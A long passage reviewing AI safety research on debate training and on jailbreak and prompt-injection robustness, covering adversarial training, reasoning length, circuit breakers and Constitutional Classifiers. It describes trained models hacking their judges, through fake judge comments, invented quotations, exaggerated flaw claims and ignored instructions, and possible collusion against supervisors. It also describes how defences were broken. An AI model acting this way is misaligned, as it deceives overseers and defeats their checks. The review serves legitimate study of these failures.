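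The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate it stayed close to its highest level. Developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays high is much more useful than one that reaches a similar peak and then declines.

The judge also remained reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It shows more clearly than accuracy when a judge is learning to accept everything. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. If it later accepts 24 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 81% to 69%, but its coefficient falls from 0.53 to 0.14.

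The baseline judge went wrong as Alice began adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

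### Limiting the critic

These results depend on a rule that limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that, with current models and rules, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

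Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward influenced him more than the instructions did.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard Bob's dishonesty as a failure in itself. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob's attacks only need to improve that answer. This is a fair defence as long as the judge can tell a real flaw from a false accusation. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from exposing Alice's error.

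Another experiment suggests that the judge was a bigger problem than the debater. The team froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but made slow progress when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy.

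The team also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Hacking emerged faster, and Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him raised accuracy a lot, almost to the level of debates with the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage.

Some simpler alternatives failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making Alice write in numbered steps lowered her accuracy. In early tests, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment, which found an ordinary critic sufficient. Google's experiments deserve more weight on this point because they more closely resemble real training,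 where Alice has time to discover tricks that work on every problem. But neither team ran a large direct comparison between a fixed critic and a learning one.

### When a critic helps an untrained judge

Because so much depends on the judge, it matters which judges can use a critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training the debaters or judges. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

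The score was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of the judge's right verdicts that it reached by checking the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
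| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Rebuttals added nothing in any pair.

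A developer could check both conditions before using debate, so this explanation is more useful than another average. But it is based on only five pairs, and the two conditions always occurred together, so it's unclear from the data whether either alone would be enough. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

The critic added 14 to 16 points in the three successful pairs, and these gains seem to be real. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about these experiments, correctly objected that the score can reward a change in guessing habits. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one that guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores about 0.40, even though both guess at random. That gap of about 10 points could account for much of the gains. But a judge that had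 merely become stricter would also have rejected more correct solutions. In those pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones.

A harder problem, raised in the same discussion, is that the critic in these tests could agree with the proposer, so it behaved more like an assistant grader than an opponent. Google's Bob started out in a similar role but stopped playing it during training. If the critic in these tests changed in the same way, the judges might not keep their good checking habits.

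### People as judges

Developers may also want people to judge debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments that used little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main test, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

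After the debate, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while the accuracy of people who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate participants began below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so about half their improvement only brought them up to chance, and their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but left many people with the wrong answer. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

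Results varied among the AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge has to be good enough to test the arguments it reads.

Nobody had trained these debaters to persuade people, and doing so could make human judges less reliable. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage in debates with known answers, and concluded that cognitive biases do compromise debate. It also cites evidence that even trained court judges are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure they hear.

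### Does scale favour the debater or the judge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to answer this with Elo ratings, which predict who will win from the difference between two players' scores. A judge with rating J beats debaters with rating D with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

If the judge and debaters have equal ratings, the judge succeeds half the time. If the debaters are 400 points ahead, it succeeds one time in eleven. The team rated many models in both roles and compared the ratings with each model's general ability. The results suggest that judges benefit more from scale than debaters do. More able models were better judges, but they were no better at misleading a judge in a debate, since their opponents were equally able.

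The estimates are less comforting when the supervised model is much stronger. With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight through debate was estimated to succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often with larger gaps. The other three methods tested succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time. The models were also instructed but not trained for their roles, so the ratings leave out what a critic learns from thousands of attempts against the same judge.

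Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied that learning, though without a critic. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school maths problems against eight judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models' accuracy on new problems hardly rose. One judge accepted a solution whose only mistake was the sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

Hacking seemed to depend more on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than on how far the judge was ahead of the model it supervised. In a comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Within each family of models, larger judges were fooled less, although the largest judges from three families differed widely. With 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not rule out that the size of the lead matters too. Only one of the judges was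 smaller than the model it supervised, and the two were about equally good at maths.

Better judges therefore seem to help, but that doesn't settle how debate will scale. The most capable model will usually have a less capable judge, unless developers keep a stronger model in reserve. Training debaters of several sizes against judges of several sizes would answer the question, but nobody has done it yet.

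### The verdict and the price

The promise that training would make debate work was partly kept. Arnesen's team found the predicted link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and Google's team showed that debate can improve the trained model even when no information is hidden from the judge. Debate also beat the baseline of a judge working without a critic, without using correct answers in training.

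However, debate partly moved the judge hacking seen in Google's baseline from the proposer to the critic, whose attempts did little damage because of a word limit. The smaller project with Qwen3-30B also got better answers from its proposer, which supports Google's main finding, but its judge became worse while Google's stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the smaller project's problems were too easy for its model, which led that team to restrict the model's private reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating Google's experiment elsewhere.

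Debate training was also slower and more complicated. Google's team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each training batch to improve Alice's solutions. But accuracy rose by about two points and did not collapse afterwards. That could make debate worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise release a model that has learned to impersonate its judge.

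Two assumptions remain untested. The first is that both debaters will try to win. Models that already cooperate against their supervisors could instead agree to fool the judge. The second is that training can overcome obfuscated arguments. These training runs provide no evidence of that because none of them used prover-estimator debate.

Supporters most want debate for tasks that nobody can check automatically, such as judging a research plan, but it is still unclear whether training works there. All the successful training so far used stories or maths with known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing the harder case by training with small models and using the verdicts of a much stronger judge, which takes no part in training, in place of known answers. They plan to work on such tasks next but give no date.

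## Do bigger models and more adversarial training make jailbreaks harder?

In Google's debate experiments, a model learned to write fake comments that led the judge to accept wrong answers. Someone who jailbreaks a chat model also looks for text that makes a model misbehave, usually to get help that its developers trained it to refuse. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads for someone else.

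Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) objects that this rate ignores the attacker's effort. If attackers get ten attempts, a model that complies on the first and a model that complies only on the tenth both score 100%. A model can get a low score by refusing nearly everything, so careful researchers also count refusals of harmless requests.

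The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, train it to respond correctly to the attacks that worked, and repeat. Its weakness is that developers can train only on attacks they know about.

Supporters have promised robustness from larger models and from enough adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that developers could keep building larger models, add some safety training before release, and get much more robust systems.

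### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had tried both bigger models and adversarial training on image classifiers for years. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels so slightly that people barely notice. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as "horse" and "truck". Classifiers get almost 100% of the ordinary pictures right, but by early 2024 the best had reached only 71% on attacked ones.

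Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 300 million artificial pictures. They fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but E stays constant. The best classifier reached 74% accuracy, so size and data did help, but the formula predicts that accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times what the best classifier needed. That is some 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the field needed better training algorithms and architectures.

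People also scored only about 90% in a small study, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score was therefore impossible, and part of the gap that researchers had been trying to close came from a flaw in the test.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wanted a language system that almost never failed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose the simple task of reading three sentences of a story and writing a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. One model wrote the sentences, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to contain an injury.

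The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote sentences that fooled it, then GPT-3 paraphrased those sentences, and finally contractors rewrote examples with a tool that suggested which words to change. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final one. On ordinary stories, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

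Reliability on ordinary inputs was a poor guide to robustness against attack. In a post about the project, Redwood Research estimated that the original classifier let an injury through in 0.003% of outputs, so finding one by random checking would cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one for about $8.

A reader of that post had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude and asked whether the project had worked. Daniel Ziegler replied that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model with 304 million parameters. He wrote that with much bigger models, "sample efficiency should increase dramatically", meaning that they should learn more from each example.

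The team later added a note to the post calling its tone "overly positive" given the "somewhat weak results". One member had since spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. But they thought poor training choices might explain the failure, so they did not count it as evidence against adversarial training in general. They moved on to simpler tasks without training a much bigger classifier.

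### Does size help on its own?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* gave Ziegler's prediction a proper test. In the acknowledgements, Howe and colleagues credit a conversation with him for helping to focus the project on scaling. They used two families of open models. Pythia has ten sizes, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is more capable, and they used sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

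They turned the models into classifiers for six yes-or-no tasks: recognising spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking a password and comparing the lengths of two words. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. They also asked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful questions. Classification let them compare tiny models with large ones, because even the smallest did well on most tasks before any attack. They counted only examples that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it, so weak models did not look fragile just because they were bad at the task.

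Each model faced up to three automated attacks: random text, an optimised attack that uses the model's internals, and an optimised attack that doesn't need them.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no difference. The team's earlier post had found that chance differences in training could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger.

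The chat models did become steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models' developers had given them safety training, and larger models learn more from it.

### Larger models learn more from each attack

Next, the team trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 examples using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, usually without hurting accuracy on ordinary inputs.

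Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so Ziegler was right about the direction of the effect. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, and the total compute was higher. Using more compute to save rounds makes sense when people have to write the attacks by hand, but not when computers can generate them easily. Larger models also kept whatever advantage they started with but did not extend it.

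Robustness carried over only partly to attacks the models had not trained on. Training on the strongest attack protected models of every size against the weaker optimised attack. When the attack text appeared in a slightly different part of the prompt, large models kept most of their protection and small models kept less. When it appeared somewhere very different, no model was reliably protected.

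The 2024 post reported the encouraging result that training on random text protected only larger models against a much stronger attack. This did not hold in the full study, where small models gained more from this kind of training, possibly because they were so easy to fool at the start.

Adversarial training greatly reduced the original failure on a fixed test, but much of the protection disappeared when the attack changed enough.

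### Who gains more from extra compute?

Attackers can spend more compute too. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the defender's spending on adversarial training against the attacker's spending needed to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)ˢ

where c is a constant for that model. If s is 1, doubling the defence also doubles what the attacker has to spend. In the study, s was below 1 at every model size.

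Suppose s is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker must spend 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much. If the defender spends ten times as much, the attacker needs to spend only 6.3 times as much. If both sides double their spending, the attack success rate goes up.

The slope describes how compute requirements grow, but not whether the attacker or the defender needs more to begin with. The attacker's figure covers a single input, while the defender trains the model once and then uses it for every input. An attacker who wants a million harmful answers therefore needs far more compute than one who wants a single answer, unless the attacks can be reused.

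Howe and colleagues think defence might still win in the long run, because the whole line moved up and to the left as models grew, meaning that c in the formula increased. If moving to a larger model doubled c, doubling the defence compute at the same time would multiply the compute an attacker needs by about 3.5 instead of 1.74. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

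This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues well beyond 12 billion parameters and that results for classifiers hold for chat models, which can fail in many more ways. It also assumes that the defender trains on the attacks people actually use, and the study found worse slopes for the defender when the attack differed from the one in training. Whether the advantage would eventually shift to the defender is still an open question, and the study gives no model size at which this would happen.

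Another assumption is that larger models take more compute to attack. This is true of optimised attacks, which run the target model many times, but attackers have other options. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute, in trillions of operations, that attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests for three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
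| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised using the model's internals | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewritten by another AI model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The largest model had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the two attacks that needed the least compute used less than three times as much against the largest model as against the smallest. These figures include running a separate model to check each answer, which takes the same compute regardless of the target's size and so narrows the differences somewhat. Templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten attempts.

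More training did not always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training. Jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the stage that taught it to follow instructions and on 90% after the final stage. In another model, dedicated safety training made the two attacks that need less computation somewhat less successful but raised the success rate of the optimised attack from 36% to 67%.

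*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, built on 22 leading models, to break their rules, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. More capable models were slightly harder to fool on average, but the link was weak. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the others, so attackers can reuse them.

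Increasing model size alone did not provide the promised protection against jailbreaks in these tests, though the models tested were well behind the strongest of late 2026.

### Can a model reason its way out of an attack?

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI proposed letting reasoning models spend longer writing out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they acknowledged that larger models had brought little robustness, if any, but suggested that longer reasoning might bring the benefits of scale.

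Researchers tested two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks. In some tasks, the attacker controlled part of a maths problem and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages.

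Harmful requests were harder to defend against. Longer reasoning helped against 35 known jailbreaks, but an AI attacker that could write new ones and learn from its failures succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, since much of the requested information also has innocent uses, and answering may not break the rules if the attacker leaves out the bad intent. This explanation is plausible, but the method was still weakest on the problem most people have in mind when they talk about jailbreaks.

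Forty human attackers also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced.

| Measure | Shortest reasoning | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Longest reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, a gain about the size of Redwood's.

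### Later tests of longer reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. They confirmed that longer reasoning helped models ignore injected instructions but made almost no difference on harmful requests. QwQ-32B, for example, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%.

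Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning is riskier when users can see it. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, but many open models show it. If each token of reasoning has a small chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals something is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p at one in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In prompt injection experiments on one model, the share of chains that revealed nothing they shouldn't fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. They caution that this isn't always dangerous, since a model can mention an injected instruction without obeying it.

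Two studies seem to disagree about whether more reasoning makes models safer against harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harm is apparent only when the model combines pieces of a text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded less often as the reasoning got shorter, and least often with no reasoning.

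*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open models on harmful and harmless requests, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b refused more of both kinds, and the other three complied with more of both. Reasoning didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A study that counts only harmful requests would therefore seem to show that reasoning makes gpt-oss-20b safer and the others less safe.

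Reasoning also changed fewer decisions than one might expect. A linear probe on the activations at the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. This could happen even if reasoning is useful, because a model may judge easy requests correctly at once. So Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model answer several times from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. In most cases where the reasoning appeared to reverse the decision, the outcome was already settled.

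These were fairly small open models, so the results may not hold for OpenAI's models. So far, longer reasoning has partly provided the promised protection against prompt injection, where the rules are clear, but not against harmful requests.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, for instance after adversarial training. It proposes that reasoning helps a model apply its rules to an attack only if the attack resembles something in its training data. If so, longer reasoning can make adversarial training more effective, but developers still have to anticipate roughly what the attacks will look like.

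## Did newer defences hold once attackers adapted to them?

Longer reasoning, like adversarial training, helps most when developers have roughly anticipated the attack. Since 2024, researchers have tried designs they hoped would also stop unforeseen attacks. Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers change what happens inside the model, while Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen the conversation.

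### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses prompts that make a model misbehave, while latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations directly. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to generalise better because activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so one perturbation can stand in for many prompts.

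1. For a harmful request, find the change to the activations that makes the model most likely to give a harmful answer. The change has a size limit and applies at four layers spread through the model.
2. Keep the change in place and train the model to refuse anyway.

The team wanted to remove bad behaviour, which earlier training seemed only to suppress. They combined the method with ordinary refusal training and with an earlier technique that disturbs only the model's input layer. On Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the most effective attack had succeeded 48.8% of the time. Refusal training alone cut that to 13.5%, and the combination cut it to 6.8%. No other attack they tried worked more than 3.3% of the time.

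The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only modestly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as much compute as refusal training alone. On the older Llama 2, the method matched or beat an established form of adversarial training on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

The researchers also jailbroke the Llama 3 model by hand, though they found this relatively hard. A separate experiment casts doubt on whether the method removes anything. The team trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then briefly retrained them on a tiny amount of the forgotten material. The models recovered about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% without the new method. So the promise was only partly kept, and the team tested only models with fewer than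 10 billion parameters.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, observed that attacks vary endlessly, but a model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it writes a harmful answer. They therefore trained against those states without using any attacks.

Their method compares the model with a frozen copy of itself on two sets of text. On harmful answers, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, or zero if the similarity is negative. It starts at 1, because the models are identical, and reaches 0 when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. On ordinary conversations, the loss is the distance between the two models' activations, which keeps the model as it was. Training puts all the weight on the harmful text at first and ends with equal weight on both. If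 someone then tricks the model into starting a harmful answer, its activations move away from those of the original model and the answer breaks down, often into nonsense.

Zou and colleagues called the approach "attack-agnostic" and said it moved away from the "traditional cat-and-mouse paradigm". In the first results, averaged over ten tests, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B, compared with 31.7% for an adversarially trained Mistral. On Llama 3 8B, compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

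Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%, but the Llama model refused 6.2% of a sample of real user conversations, up from 2.2%. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would be about 40,000 more refusals daily. The protection was also strongest for kinds of harm close to those in the training data, so developers still had to anticipate the kinds of harm, though not the specific attacks.

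The paper also includes a simple baseline, a linear probe that monitored the activations and stopped the answer if it detected harm. On a set of five tests, the probe cut Mistral's compliance from 80.6% to 19.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%, with about the same number of unnecessary refusals. The probe achieved most of the gain with much less effort. Zou and colleagues cautioned that the attackers in this test did not know the probe was there.

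Circuit breakers also failed once attackers adapted to them. In one of the original tests, an attacker with direct access to the model adjusted the numbers that encode the prompt, and succeeded only 9.6% of the time against Llama with circuit breakers. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and succeeded 100% of the time against circuit-breaker models.

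Users of a hosted chat service can't attack the model this way, and Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to ordinary prompts. But Zou and colleagues had included such tests to represent the worst case, and there the defence failed completely. The promise was therefore partly kept for text attacks, but not for attackers with direct access to the model.

### Why first numbers flatter a defence

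Schwinn argues that overly optimistic tests of new defences have slowed progress since the field's early work on images. The tests are too optimistic because researchers use existing attacks, which were built to beat older systems, and a new defence can block them all just by being different. An attacker who knows how the defence works will look for whatever it misses, so a fair test, called an adaptive evaluation, needs people who know the defence and have time to study it.

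A low attack success rate also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. If a defence blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks, an attacker needs only one of the remaining ten and can reuse it.

### Classifiers that screen the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) protects a model with separate classifiers and leaves the model itself unchanged. The team wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", that separates permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, from forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The team expanded this set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known jailbreak styles. They trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to score the answer after every token, so that it can stop a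 harmful answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues promised less than the earlier teams. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. They argued that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need many detailed and reliable answers, so a trick that works once is of little use. They illustrated this with a task made up of separate steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak would make them succeed together.

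The team offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 180 people who knew how the system was built spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This tested the defence much better than a list of old attacks would have.

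But the system that passed the test of 3,000 hours of human attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a practical version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The team did not put this version through the human attacks, so the paper shows robustness to those attacks and practicality in different systems.

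### The second generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that continued attacks on the original design had produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. One weakness was that the output classifier read answers without seeing the questions.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both, then looked for ways to use less compute. In the table, a high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak got such answers to all eight.

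| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

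The last design, meant for everyday use, runs a linear probe on activations the model already computes, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Two changes to the probe's training mattered. The team averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a refusal, and gave most weight to the tokens it scored as most likely harmful, so that a harmless opening doesn't distort the result. The strongest defence therefore includes a linear probe, the simple baseline that sparse autoencoders could not beat.

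This is real progress on robustness and cost, though its exact size is uncertain. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could be partly luck. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the original design's rate was only 0.073% when the team measured it again, so the new design accounts for little of that drop.

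The zeros in the table apply only to Anthropic's bounty programme. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Some attacks on the original system made the model less useful. Two of them cut its score on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Because the damage varied so much, the team expects attackers to find methods that harm performance less.

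The original classifiers did not hold up, since people needed only a few days' work to find each universal jailbreak. The successor has done better against its developer's own testers, but outsiders have yet to assess it.

### What official evaluators find

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading systems, often with the developers' cooperation. In its first published tests, four models gave harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time when researchers repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

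Since then, jailbreaking has become much harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. But they succeeded on both, and the institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

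The comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. In a talk that month, Xander Davies of the institute put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Models whose weights anyone can download are much easier to break, because users can switch off the added safeguards.

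As in the institute's earlier competition with Gray Swan AI, the differences between systems had little to do with capability. The institute attributes them mainly to how much work each company had done on its defences. Scale may still help defensive classifiers, since Sharma and colleagues found that larger ones, trained on more data, caught more jailbreaks.

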